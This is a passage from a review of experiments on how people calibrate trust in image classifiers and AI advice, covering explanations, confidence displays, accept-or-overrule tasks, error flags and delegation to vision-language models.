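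Specialists also need help spotting a model's errors. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts looked at blood-cell images and agreed with 12 of 30 wrong predictions (40 percent), even though they could see how uncertain the model was. Explaining the source of the uncertainty moved their confidence in the right direction in two of the three kinds of case. The result is preliminary because only five experts took part.

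A system's makers can also warn users about its limitations in advance. In May 2026, Ventura and colleagues published a test of such warnings with their 418 participants, who were members of the British public. Each person judged 15 predictions about skin lesions, each shown with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a saliency map. For each prediction, they rated their trust in it, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy from 0 to 100.

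Beforehand, one group received a briefing without examples. A second group saw two confident predictions, a third saw two uncertain ones, and a fourth saw one of each. The fifth group also saw one of each, and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change the prediction.

The group given this warning had a higher average trust rating (about 73) than the group without examples (67), although a warning might be expected to lower trust. The warning may not have caused the difference, because the warned group also saw examples, and its ratings did not differ significantly from those of people who saw the same kinds of example without the warning.

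It is also unclear whether the warning improved average calibration. Ventura and colleagues compared the trust ratings with six measures of the classifier's performance, and the warned group differed significantly from the group without examples on only three. The briefings accounted for about 3 percent of the variation in calibration, while the set of 15 cases people saw accounted for about 31 percent.

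The study did not measure reliance, because participants never had to accept, reject or act on a prediction. It also cannot show whether the saliency maps helped, because every participant saw them.

Researchers now often run prediction tests with language models instead of people, which is easier on a large scale. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that the models can predict the answers without using the explanations. A language model's high score is therefore weak evidence that an explanation would help a person.

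### Why the results conflict

Some of the disagreement comes from how many wrong answers each experiment included. Yang and colleagues report that explanations raised correct predictions from 49.8 to 55.0 percent, but the classifier was wrong on two thirds of their photographs. If people were just as good at predicting its successes and its errors when it was 80 percent accurate, explanations would lower correct predictions from 74.7 to 71.9 percent. Explanations would make no overall difference at about 64 percent accuracy. Above that, the suspicion they add would reduce the number of correct predictions, though it may still be worthwhile where missing an error is much more serious than checking a right answer unnecessarily.

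The task also matters. For Folke and colleagues' participants, an odd saliency map was a warning that the network might be wrong. Shen and Huang had already told their participants that the network was wrong, so an odd map gave them no new information and only distracted them. Tests also differ in whether people can still see the explanation when they make their predictions. Glasgow and colleagues' neighbour images may have worked mainly as hints about the photograph on the screen, whereas Colin and colleagues' participants had to apply what they had learned to new pictures.

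The kind of explanation probably accounts for much of the rest. In ExAG, related answers helped more than heatmaps, and in CX-ToM, statements about which features would change a label scored higher than saliency maps. Related answers and feature statements both give people information about how the system interpreted the image. A heatmap shows only which parts of the image influenced the label. That is enough when the location is suspicious, like the snow behind a husky. But if the classifier has confused two kinds of fox, the map may highlight the same features a person would have looked at.

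## Experiments in which people accept or overrule the classifier's label

Many users of a classifier see only a picture and a label, with no heatmap or written explanation, and have to decide whether to keep the label. Ingram and colleagues studied this decision in an experiment with AlexNet as the classifier and 74 people, mostly students, recruited at the University of Glasgow.

### Clear and blurred pictures

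Each person saw 160 pictures of things such as animals, vehicles, food and household objects. AlexNet's labels were right for half of them and wrong for the rest. The researchers also cropped half of the pictures and blurred them on the screen. There were 40 pictures for each combination of clear or blurred image and right or wrong label.

Before AlexNet's label appeared, the person rated how familiar the picture's contents were, from 0 to 100. Once the label was on the screen, they rated how accurately it described the picture and how much they trusted the classifier. They then accepted the label by leaving it in place or overruled it by typing their own. Anyone who thought a label was wrong but had nothing better to offer could type "No" or "Don't Know". The table gives the averages:

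| Label and picture | Trust rating | Accuracy rating | Labels accepted | Familiarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, clear | 72 | 92 | 87% | 93 |
| Right, blurred | 51 | 59 | 60% | 41 |
| Wrong, blurred | 36 | 34 | 31% | 30 |
| Wrong, clear | 24 | 10 | 7% | 92 |

AlexNet was right 50 percent of the time. People accepted about 46 percent of its labels and gave an average trust rating of about 46, so average calibration looks good on both measures. The acceptance rate is better evidence of this than the trust rating, because a participant who did nothing would have accepted every label. The trust scale ran from "not at all" to "entirely", so a rating of 46 is not an estimate that 46 labels in 100 are right. The slider also returned to 50 before every picture, so a participant who barely moved it would seem almost perfectly calibrated.

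Case-by-case calibration was very good for clear pictures and much weaker for blurred ones. The acceptance rates imply a discrimination score (d') of about 2.6 for clear pictures and 0.75 for blurred ones. People correctly accepted or overruled the label for 90 percent of clear pictures and 64 percent of blurred ones. The overall acceptance rate hardly changed, at 47 percent for clear pictures and 46 percent for blurred ones. People were therefore worse at picking out errors when they couldn't check a label easily, but they were no more trusting or suspicious overall.

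People rejected 13 percent of the right labels on clear pictures. AlexNet's odd vocabulary, which includes "ice bear" for polar bear, may explain some of these rejections, especially because only about half of the participants considered themselves native English speakers.

People who said in a questionnaire that they tend to trust machines accepted slightly more of the classifier's correct labels and no more of its wrong ones. But the correlations were tiny (0.15 at most), and their reported significance seems to depend on counting each person four times, once for each version of the screen they used. With one data point per person, correlations of this size would probably not be significant.

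### Three ways to display confidence

The four versions of the screen differed in whether and how they showed AlexNet's confidence score. One showed no score, another coloured the label red, yellow or green for low, medium or high confidence, a third gave a percentage, and the last had a bar graph of the five most probable labels. Each participant used every version for 40 pictures.

| Display | Trust rating | Labels accepted | Seconds per picture | People who preferred it |
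|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7 | 46.2% | 16.4 | 7% |
| Coloured label | 45.6 | 45.3% | 17.1 | 17% |
| Percentage | 47.5 | 46.2% | 18.2 | 26% |
| Bar graph | 45.3 | 47.3% | 19.2 | 50% |

The three displays had no significant effect on trust (F = 1.66, p = 0.18). Ingram and colleagues had expected them to raise it, but half of the labels were wrong, so higher trust alone would not have been an improvement. A more useful display would make people trust and accept the right labels more and the wrong ones less, but none of the three did this for either measure.

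There are several possible reasons. People could check the clear pictures for themselves, and a classifier that is wrong half the time may seem too unreliable for its confidence to matter much. AlexNet may also have been nearly as confident in its wrong labels as in its right ones, in which case no way of showing its confidence could have helped much.

When asked which version they would choose to label another 1,000 pictures quickly, 93 percent of people still picked one with a confidence display, and half picked the bar graph, which was the slowest to use. People also said they would rather work with the classifier again than alone.

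In a follow-up experiment in *Calibrating Trust Between Humans and Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Ingram, 2023), 49 people judged 240 labels from SqueezeNet, another older network. This time the screen showed confidence information, a Grad-CAM heatmap, both or neither. Average trust ranged from 63.5 to 65.4 across the four versions, again with no significant difference. People felt they understood the classifier's decisions slightly better with the heatmap than with no extra information (72 compared with 69 out of 100), but most preferred a version that included confidence information.

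### Checking the label or trusting the classifier

The main weakness of the design is that people can check the label on a clear picture for themselves. If they could recognise every picture, they would accept every correct label and reject every wrong one. Their acceptance rate would then equal the classifier's accuracy, and both kinds of calibration would look perfect even if they had no opinion of the classifier. The results for clear pictures are close to this, so they mainly show that people can recognise everyday objects.

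The SqueezeNet experiment has the same problem. Its participants found the pictures easy to label, with an average ease rating of 82 out of 100. They left about 73 percent of the labels uncorrected, close to the 75 percent that were right, but they could have done this just by looking at the pictures.

Even the trust ratings partly measure what people thought of the label in front of them. Ingram and colleagues told participants to base these ratings on their whole experience of the classifier. The pictures came in random order, so the classifier's earlier record was, on average, the same for all four groups of pictures. If people had followed the instruction strictly, average trust would have been about the same in every group, but it ranged from 72 to 24.

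The follow-up can separate the effect of experience with the classifier from that of the current label, because SqueezeNet was right 90 percent of the time in some blocks of pictures and 60 percent in others. When the label was right, trust averaged 76 in the more reliable blocks and 63 in the less reliable ones. When it was wrong, the averages were 57 and 43. Experience with the classifier therefore affected trust, but a 30-point difference in accuracy changed it by only 13 or 14 points. Whether the current label was right changed it by about 19. Ingram concludes that reliability over the block mattered more than the individual label, which is hard to reconcile with these averages.

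Researchers can reduce the influence of the current label by asking for ratings less often. In *Modeling the quantum-like dynamics of human reliability ratings in Human-AI interactions* (2025), 34 people judged whether faces were real or computer-generated, then saw the verdict of a simulated AI. They rated the AI's reliability only after each block of 28 faces. They still had to judge its reliability largely by how often it agreed with them, so someone who was bad at the task could rate an accurate classifier as unreliable.

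Blurring the pictures is another partial solution, because people who can't make out a picture have to rely on what they think of the classifier. Ingram took the idea from an experiment with an automated baggage scanner, whose users couldn't easily check cluttered bags for weapons.

A rough calculation suggests how well the blur worked. Suppose that people could make out a share r of the blurred pictures and always judged those labels correctly. On the rest, they accepted a share t of the labels, whether right or wrong. Then:

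share of right labels accepted = r + (1 − r) × t

share of wrong labels accepted = (1 − r) × t

The observed shares of 60 and 31 percent give an r of about 29 percent and a t of about 44 percent. On these assumptions, people who had only the classifier to go on accepted about 44 percent of its labels, when it was right half the time. This is closer to a measure of trust than the acceptance rate for clear pictures, but it assumes that people could make out the correctly and incorrectly labelled pictures equally well, and they probably couldn't. They found the blurred pictures with correct labels more familiar, and Ingram and colleagues accept that this may explain some of the difference in trust and acceptance.

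### Better and worse assistants

AlexNet was equally accurate for everyone, so the Glasgow experiment can't show whether people rely more on a better classifier. Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers compared three AI assistants of different accuracy in *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*. They asked 132 online workers to sort 256 pictures into 16 everyday categories, such as bear, bicycle and oven. The pictures had eight levels of noise, from none to so much that people could do little better than guess.

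The researchers trained the same network, VGG-19, on noisy pictures for three lengths of time. This produced one assistant less accurate than people, one about as accurate and one more accurate. Each person classified 256 pictures, 192 with one of the assistants and 64 alone. The assistant's answer appeared beside the picture as a grid of the 16 categories, with darker green for those it was more confident in. People chose a category, said how confident they were, and then saw the correct answer.

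People did better with any of the three assistants than alone, and more accurate assistants helped more. Even the least accurate one helped, because its confidence was sometimes high on pictures people were unsure about.

Tejeda Lemus and colleagues describe people's reliance on the assistant as close to optimal. Their standard is the accuracy people would reach if, whenever they and the assistant disagreed, they sided with whichever was right. People came close to this with all three assistants. But with the two better assistants, they also did about as well as the assistant alone, so always copying it must also have come close to the optimum. The claim that people showed no automation bias is also weaker than it sounds, because the test was whether they did as well as someone who always copied the assistant, and people can rely on an assistant far too much without copying it every time.

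The result for the least accurate assistant is more convincing, because people who had its help did better than people working alone, even though they would have done worse if they had always copied it.

In this experiment, people saw the advice at the same time as the picture, so their own answer is unknown. Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, found a way to estimate how often people switched to the assistant's answer in such cases. They first used the pictures that people labelled alone to estimate each person's ability and each picture's difficulty. Together these give the chance p that the person would have labelled the picture correctly without help. If s is the chance of switching to the assistant's answer after a disagreement, then for pictures that the assistant gets right:

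chance of a correct final answer = p + (1 − p) × s

If a person would get 60 percent of such pictures right alone and gets 80 percent right with the assistant, the assistant has added 20 of the 40 percentage points available, so s is 50 percent. The full model has a similar equation for pictures that the assistant gets wrong, and s can vary with the person's confidence, the assistant's confidence and which assistant is used.

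The researchers tested the model by running the task in two ways. Sixty people saw the advice with the picture, and another 75 gave their own answer first, so the researchers could see directly when they switched. The estimated switching in the first group followed the same pattern as the observed switching in the second. People switched more often when they were unsure, when the assistant was confident and when the assistant was more accurate overall. Nobody had told them how accurate it was, so they must have learned this from the feedback or inferred it from the confidence display.

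People therefore relied on the assistant more when it was more accurate overall and, to some extent, when it was more likely to be right about a particular picture. The second effect may depend on the green shading, which was always present here. The same group later varied the shading in *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers).

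People averaged 57, 62 and 68 percent accuracy with the three assistants when the advice came with the picture, and 56, 61 and 65 percent when it came after their own answer. Answering first therefore made no clear difference to accuracy.

Tejeda and colleagues also compared people's switching habits with randomly generated ones, and found that the average person's habits did better than 87 to 97 percent of them, depending on the assistant. Random habits are fairly easy to beat, since some are absurd, such as following the assistant only when it is unsure. The researchers suggest that people did well because they are experts at recognising everyday objects and got feedback after every picture. Outside the laboratory, users often don't know the subject or never learn whether the label was right.

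### Recording the person's own answer first

Almog (2025), in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, used the same 16 categories but told people in advance that the classifier was 85 percent accurate. The 220 participants labelled 50 noisy pictures each. They answered first and could then switch to the classifier's label if it differed from theirs. A correct final answer on one randomly chosen picture earned a $5 bonus.

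In the control group, people's first answers were right about 47 percent of the time. When the classifier disagreed, they switched to its label 79 percent of the time, which raised their accuracy to 80.9 percent. Always switching would have raised it to 85 percent, so they relied on the classifier too little.

They did have some idea of when to switch. A person who switched in 79 percent of disagreements at random would have the following accuracy:

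0.79 × 85% + 0.21 × 47% ≈ 77%

(Pictures on which the person and the classifier agree need no separate term, because the final answer is the same either way.) By choosing when to switch, people therefore scored about 4 points higher than they would have by switching at random. But they kept their own answers in a fifth of disagreements, and scored about 4 points lower than if they had always switched.

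The experiment mainly tested whether people use a classifier less when someone is watching. Half of the participants learned at the start that a researcher would hold a short video call afterwards to review how often they had switched. They switched 6.9 percentage points less often than the control group, and their final accuracy was 78.2 percent. Almog calculates that the answers they kept instead of switching were right only about a quarter of the time. The classifier, the pictures and the bonus were the same in both groups, so a lower switch rate doesn't necessarily mean lower trust. Some people may have believed the classifier was right but not wanted to be seen depending on it.

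Recording the first answer removes the cases in which the person and the classifier would have agreed anyway, but it doesn't fully separate trust from checking. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), a study of workers doing a similar task, points out that some people who misjudge a picture can find the right answer by looking again with the classifier's suggestion in mind. For example, someone might first see a truck in the noise, then read "oven" and make out the door and the dials. The switch counts as reliance, although the person has checked the label and found it correct.

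Switching would be much better evidence of trust on pictures that the classifier gets right but people find extremely difficult.

### Other designs and newer models

Researchers can also keep the picture the same and change who seems to be giving the advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people have 7 or 10 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. After answering, they see a recommendation that they believe comes from either an AI or a human analyst. The label is equally easy to check in both cases, so a difference in how often people follow it would show what they think of the source.

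Like blur, unfamiliar categories can make a classifier's labels hard to check, even when the photographs are sharp. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) asks people to tell Le Conte's sparrows from Savannah sparrows after seeing three examples of each. In one condition, the AI's label appears below each photograph, and nobody learns whether their answers are right. This is close to the position of someone using an app to identify an unfamiliar plant.

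Experiments in which people accept or overrule labels from current vision-language models are hard to find. Almog and *Barriers to AI Adoption* date from 2025, but both used pictures and classifier answers from a project published in 2022.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports more recent figures for AI advice in general. On 122 low-confidence items, people adopted the AI's suggestion 77 percent of the time when it was right and 61 percent when it was wrong. This implies a d' of only about 0.5, lower than for the blurred pictures in Glasgow. The two results are not directly comparable, because the tasks differed and the researchers deliberately chose low-confidence items. However, it is most important for people to catch a system's mistakes on such items.

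## Deciding when to step in, and the effect of confidence signals

Before seeing the classifier's label, a person deciding whether to step in can't check it against the picture. Their decision depends on how well they expect the classifier to do and how well they think they could do themselves.

Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, found that people are poor at judging whether their own answers are right. Their two main experiments, with 902 people, used 100 ImageNet photographs with ten possible labels each. In one condition, participants could label a photograph or hand it to a classifier without seeing its answer. In another, the classifier chose which photographs to hand to people. People and the classifier together beat the classifier alone only when the classifier did the choosing. Participants did little better after learning a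 sensible rule, to keep the photographs they were certain about and hand over the rest. They were willing to use the classifier and tried to follow the rule, but they were often certain of wrong answers and unsure of right ones.

A signal from the classifier can only help people know when the classifier is likely to fail. The decision to step in also depends on their views of their own ability, which the signal can't correct.

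### Fifty pictures, five seconds each

Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, studied that half on its own by using pictures that people find easy. They chose clear photographs of single objects from ten categories, such as aeroplanes, cats and ships. Each participant worked through 50 pictures with one classifier and 50 with another.

On each trial, the screen showed the picture and a message from the classifier, either "I Need Assistance" or "I Do Not Need Assistance". The person had five seconds to decide whether to step in. If they did, they typed their own label. Otherwise, the classifier's label counted as the team's. The screen showed the classifier's label and a confidence score from 0 to 100 only after this. The person then rated their trust in the classifier, based on the whole session so far.

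The team score was the average of the points for each picture:

| | Classifier's label is right | Classifier's label is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person steps in | 0 | 100 |
| Person leaves it to the classifier | 100 | 0 |

Stepping in needlessly lowered the score as much as missing an error did, so the score is equivalent to the percentage of correct guesses in a prediction task. Both classifiers were 80 percent accurate, so a participant who never stepped in would score 80.

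The two classifiers differed only in the source of their confidence scores. One used the raw class probability from softmax, which only compares the ten categories with each other, so a picture that vaguely resembles a deer can still get a high score for "deer" if it resembles the other nine even less. The other used learned self-assessment, in which a second network received the values the classifier had computed from the picture. Engineers trained this network to output 1 when the label was right and 0 when it was wrong, so it could learn what tends to accompany errors. For example, the classifier was right on only about half of the aeroplanes but on 99 percent of the ships.

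On test pictures, the raw probabilities for right and wrong labels overlapped heavily. The learned scores were mostly close to 1 for right labels and close to 0 for wrong ones.

In the first round, with eight participants, the program requested help whenever the confidence score fell below a threshold. The threshold started at 50, dropped by 5 when a person ignored a request, and rose by 5 when a person stepped in without one. The table shows average results per session. The last four rows are calculated from the first two, assuming the classifier was right on exactly 40 of the 50 pictures.

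| | Raw class probability | Learned self-assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Needless takeovers | 9.4 | 4.1 |
| Errors missed | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| Team accuracy | 90% | 95% |
| Right labels left alone (JPT) | 77% | 90% |
| Wrong labels caught (JNT) | 53% | 76% |
| d' | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Pictures left to the classifier | 71% | 77% |

With raw probabilities, people made about 14 bad decisions in 50 and scored about 72. They would have scored 80 by doing nothing, although the team's labels would then have been 80 percent accurate instead of 90. With learned self-assessment, people scored about 87.

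Reported trust was about 34 percent higher with learned self-assessment (p = 0.0002). In the second round, with eight more people, it was about 52 percent higher, and Warmsley and colleagues again found significantly less over-reliance and under-reliance and better team accuracy. This round replaced the threshold with a network that determined when to request help. The researchers trained it to predict whether a person would step in, based on the confidence score and an estimate of the person's trust. This is an odd target because people don't always step in when their help is needed.

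### Whether the extra trust was justified

If trust means an expectation that labels will be right, people should have trusted the two classifiers equally. A 34 percent difference means that they trusted at least one of them too much or too little. The relative increase doesn't show which, because a rating could have risen from 60 to 80 or from 70 to 94, and only the first increase would make it match the 80 percent accuracy.

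But the classifiers that participants rated also requested help, and the one with learned self-assessment was more useful because it timed its requests better. Participants probably trusted it more for that reason. This trust may also have improved their view of its labels, since in a questionnaire afterwards they judged it the better performer overall.

The takeovers are easier to interpret than the trust ratings. People left slightly more pictures to the classifier with learned self-assessment, which brought their reliance a little closer to its accuracy. Their general bias towards trust hardly changed (c was about −0.3 with both classifiers), but d' rose substantially, which means that they got much better at choosing which pictures to leave. Their case-by-case calibration therefore improved, however the trust ratings are interpreted.

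Their higher d' doesn't mean they understood the classifier better, because someone who obeyed every request without looking at the picture would also have a higher d' with the better signal. The sample was also small and unusual. All 16 participants were engineers and scientists at HRL Laboratories, where the researchers work, and had experience with AI.

Warmsley and colleagues suggest that Ingram and colleagues' confidence displays had no effect on trust because they used raw class probabilities. This is plausible, but the new experiment had no condition without a signal, so the poor signal may have lowered trust as much as the good one raised it.

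### Showing or hiding the score

Tejeda Lemus and colleagues compared showing a classifier's confidence with hiding it, using noisy pictures and three classifiers like those in their earlier experiment. This time, each of the 135 participants worked with one classifier and gave their own answer before seeing its advice. About half saw the green confidence shading, and the others saw only the classifier's top choice, always in the same green.

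| Classifier | Effect of display on odds of switching | Effect of display on odds of a right final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Less accurate than people | up 56% | down 23% |
| About as accurate | up 41% | no clear change |
| More accurate | down 30% | up 14% |

These odds mean that if people switched half the time without the display, they would switch 61 percent of the time with it for the weakest classifier and 41 percent for the best.

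The display therefore made people rely more on the weakest classifier and less on the best. Although both changes look like mistakes when judged by average reliance, accuracy rose with the best classifier, probably because people who saw its confidence switched less often but on better-chosen pictures. With the weakest classifier, they switched more often and did worse.

Tejeda Lemus and colleagues think the weakest classifier's scores misled people, because they were the furthest from its real accuracy. That classifier was also the only one not trained on noisy pictures. But the three classifiers differed in both accuracy and the quality of their scores, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The display also showed the classifier's second and third choices, which may also have helped or distracted people.

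In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked 126 people to choose which of three places a city photograph came from, then showed them an AI's suggestion with a confidence percentage and let them revise their answers. The AI was 70 percent accurate in every group. Only its confidence varied, averaging 60, 70 or 80 percent depending on the group.

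| Average confidence | Suggestions adopted | Gain in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 |
| 70% (correct) | 57% | 11.9 |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 |

When the AI's confidence was ten points too low or too high, people lost at least 40 percent of the benefit of its advice. Only 29 percent of the underconfident AI's users and 26 percent of the overconfident AI's users identified the problem, and trust ratings were similar in all three groups.

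The researchers repeated the experiment with 126 people who learned during a trial phase whether the AI's scores were too high or too low, and got feedback on each answer. About three quarters recognised the problem, and users of the overconfident AI adopted less wrong advice. But they also trusted its predictions less and rejected more of its correct advice, so their final accuracy did not improve significantly. Telling people that an AI is overconfident gives them a reason to doubt all its answers, but doesn't help them identify the wrong ones.

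### Calibrated scores and informative scores

Engineers call a confidence score calibrated if labels with a score of 80 are right 80 percent of the time. Calibrated scores can still be useless for spotting errors. Suppose a classifier labels 80 of 100 pictures correctly and gives every label a score of 80. Its scores are perfectly calibrated, but they don't distinguish the 20 errors from the rest. Another classifier might give 60 to every right label and 50 to every wrong one. Its scores are badly calibrated, but anyone who learns the pattern can catch every error. To calibrate their trust case by case, people need scores that distinguish right labels from wrong ones.

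Standard calibration methods mostly stretch or shift the scores without changing which labels score higher than others. The scores then match accuracy more closely but are no better at distinguishing wrong labels from correct ones, so there is little reason to expect a large effect on which labels people trust.

Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, tested whether calibrating a model's predicted probabilities affects people's decisions. They used rain forecasts and loan applications, not images. In the rain task, 150 people saw 20 forecasts each and rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In the loan task, 175 people rated how likely they would be to approve each of 20 loans, then saw the predicted chance of repayment and could change their rating. Calibration reduced the average gap between the predicted probabilities and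 the real frequencies from 8.9 to 0.8 percentage points for rain, and from 6.4 to 0.6 for loans. But it made no real difference to people's trust ratings or to how closely their decisions followed the predictions.

The researchers also tried adjusting the calibrated probabilities for the way people perceive them. According to prospect theory, a theory of decisions under risk by the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky, a stated probability p feels like

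w(p) = p^γ ÷ [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ)

Nizri and colleagues used a γ of 0.71, at which a stated 90 percent feels like 79 percent and a stated 10 percent feels like 17 percent. The adjustment reverses this, so the screen shows a real chance of 79 percent as about 90 percent.

People's decisions followed these adjusted predictions more closely than the calibrated ones in both tasks, while their trust ratings again stayed about the same. It is debatable whether this is an improvement, because the displayed probabilities were deliberately more extreme than the true ones, and following a prediction closely is good only when the prediction is reliable. Nizri and colleagues did not measure whether people made better decisions.

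People can also learn to correct a miscalibrated score. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, told 200 people that an AI was judging which colour of moving dots was most numerous. The numbers of dots were equal, so the AI's confidence score was the only clue to whether its answer would be marked right or wrong. Each person predicted the result 50 times and got immediate feedback on each prediction. The AI was right half the time, and its scores were roughly accurate, too high, too low or reversed (high confidence meant a probable error).

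| Scores | Right predictions, first 10 trials | Right predictions, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly accurate | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

By the end, people did as well with confidence scores that were too high or too low as with accurate ones. Reversed scores contained just as much information, but 44 percent of the people who saw them never learned to use them.

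Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model in which the person converts the score c into a perceived chance v that the AI is right:

log[v ÷ (1 − v)] = b + w × log[c ÷ (1 − c)]

Here b is the person's baseline trust and w is their sensitivity to the score. The two roughly correspond to average and case-by-case calibration. People who saw inflated scores lowered b, people who saw scores that were too low raised it, and both groups became more sensitive to differences between scores. With reversed scores, w has to become negative. In the people who failed to learn, w only fell to about zero, so they ended up ignoring the score.

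People reached a d' of only about 2.2 with the accurate scores, even though the conditions were very favourable. The scores for right and wrong answers were four standard deviations apart (a d' of 4), far more than the average confidence display probably offers, and the feedback was immediate. Users of a plant app who seldom find out whether a label was right would have much less chance to learn.

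### Flagging doubtful pictures

A system can also turn its confidence score into a simple flag. This is especially useful for pictures that don't fit any category the classifier was trained on. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs, for example, has to label a squirrel as one or the other. Engineers have developed separate methods to detect these pictures and lower their confidence scores.

In *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, Harris, Capiola and colleagues had 130 people supervise what they believed was a cat and dog classifier. Each of five screens showed 15 labelled pictures for 18 seconds. Five of the labels were wrong, and all five had a yellow border to signal low confidence. Participants started with a $5 bonus and lost 25 cents for every picture that ended up with the wrong label. The errors were mixed-up cats and dogs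 for one group, and squirrels and other small mammals for the other.

People corrected an average of 4.57 of the five errors per screen when the errors were cats and dogs, and 4.25 when they were other animals. They were also slightly slower with the cats and dogs (9.6 seconds against 9.1). The group that saw other animals rated their understanding of how the classifier worked higher (3.18 out of 5 against 2.85). The two groups' ratings of its performance and of their willingness to rely on it did not differ significantly.

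Harris and colleagues suggest that people who saw the squirrels became complacent because the flags made such obvious sense, though they note that the difference is small and could be due to chance. Participants already knew the classifier could handle only cats and dogs, so anyone who saw a squirrel knew its label was wrong, and the flag did little more than save them time.

The yellow borders were a perfect signal, and some people corrected only the yellow pictures. Many others still checked the green ones. One complained of having to check every box, adding, "In my opinion that defeats the purpose of the algorithm". Checking the green pictures was reasonable, since five screens are not much evidence that a flag never misses an error, and each missed error cost money.

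Both groups had flags, so the experiment can't show how much flags help. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) has a design better suited to this question. In selective prediction, a model hands its doubtful cases to people. Here, people review wildlife-camera pictures that a model has passed to them, and are told that the model passed the picture on, what label it predicted, both or neither. This separates the effect of the flag from that of the label.

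### Showing a cue only when it should matter

People may stop noticing a signal that is always on the screen, and spoken warnings quickly become annoying. *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction* (Fukuchi and Yamada, 2023) therefore introduces Pred-RC, a program that shows the classifier's confidence only when it predicts that seeing it will bring a person's reliance closer to the classifier's chance of success.

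One experiment used images of distorted characters, the kind websites use to keep out bots. For each of 60 images, before seeing the AI's answer, a person chose whether to type the characters or leave the image to the AI. The images came in four visual styles. The AI could read 90 percent of one style, 60 percent of another and none of the other two, which were missing from its training data.

For each image, Pred-RC uses the person's earlier choices to predict how likely they are to leave the task to the AI with and without seeing its confidence score. It compares both predictions with the AI's estimated chance of success. In one case, the AI had an estimated 85 percent chance of reading the image correctly. Pred-RC predicted a 66 percent chance that the person would rely on the AI if they saw the score and a 35 percent chance if they didn't. Showing the score would reduce the gap between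 predicted reliance and the AI's chance of success from 50 points to about 20, so Pred-RC showed it, and the person correctly chose the AI.

The researchers trained Pred-RC on the choices of 151 people and tested it on 52 others. They measured how well people's choices matched the images that the AI could read. When a program showed scores at random, people's choices got worse as it showed fewer scores. With Pred-RC, choices stayed about as good (p = 0.007 for the difference between the trends). But the people who saw random scores came from the training group, so the researchers did not randomly assign participants to the two methods.

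Of the 45 participants who left comments, 21 said they had looked at visual features, such as a blue background, when deciding, and most of them had worked out which styles the AI could read. Once a person knows this, a confidence score adds little for most images, which may be why Pred-RC could leave out so many scores.

The rule behind Pred-RC is flawed because it treats reliance as ideal when it equals the AI's chance of success. If the AI has a 60 percent chance of reading an image correctly and the person has an 84 percent chance, the rule has the person read it 40 percent of the time, when they should always read it themselves. This mattered little here because most of the AI's estimated chances were close to 0 or 100 percent. Fukuchi and Yamada acknowledge that the method ignores people's ability, and their participants misread about 16 percent of the images they didn't leave to the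 AI.

### Delegating to vision-language models

In *Trust in Vision-Language Models*, Chiatti, Piccolo and colleagues (2025) used a pilot workshop to study the same choice with vision-language models. They treated trust as a decision to delegate a task. People over-trust a model if they delegate because they overestimate its ability, and under-trust it if they keep a task because they underestimate its ability. A person who thinks the model would do better but still does the task counts as inconsistent, like a driver who thinks an automatic gearbox works better but prefers a manual one.

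In a workshop, eight people working in pairs asked models about short videos of everyday actions. Video-LLaMA, a small model that could process the videos, answered about 30 percent of the questions correctly. GPT-4o, which got only written descriptions, answered 75 percent correctly. Participants lost trust in Video-LLaMA after a few bad answers, and found GPT-4o's answers more believable even when they were wrong. Fluent wording may act as an unintended confidence signal that is just as strong when the answer is wrong. The workshop didn't record how often participants would have delegated, so it can't show how well their trust matched either model's accuracy.

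A larger follow-up suggests that a choice between delegating and not delegating is too simple. Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026), in *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, asked 56 people, most of them computer science students, what they would do with a similar video in future. Of their 392 answers, 12 percent were to delegate completely, 29 percent were to reject the AI's help, and 59 percent were to use the AI but check its output. People were much more willing to delegate when the AI's answer came with a diagram of the people, objects and actions in the video. The groups were too small and uneven to measure this effect precisely, and greater willingness to delegate doesn't show that people were delegating the right videos.

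### When a confidence signal helps

Case-by-case calibration improves when a signal separates right labels from wrong ones better than the person already can. Engineers can check whether the signal separates them at all without recruiting anyone, by comparing the scores of right and wrong labels on a test set. If the two sets of scores overlap almost completely, no way of displaying them will help people find the errors. Learned self-assessment separated right labels from wrong ones on Warmsley and colleagues' pictures, but it may fail to do so on pictures unlike those in its training data.

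The second part depends on the user and the picture. The supervisor of a cat and dog classifier learns almost nothing new from a flag on a squirrel, but a flag on an unfamiliar plant could be the only warning its user gets. That user is also the least able to notice if the scores are too high or too low, and so needs scores that are both informative and calibrated. People who get prompt feedback can learn to correct for a consistent bias in the scores.

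## How trust changes over repeated sessions and when accuracy changes

"Rising trust" can mean that people predict a classifier better, rely on it more, or rate it higher. Only better prediction is always an improvement. Someone who accepts every label from a plant app that is right 80 percent of the time should rely on it less, while someone who rates the same app as useless should rate it higher. The three measures can also move in opposite directions. Someone who learns that the app fails on grasses can predict it better, but may rate it lower and use it less.

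### Repeated sessions with X-ToM and CX-ToM

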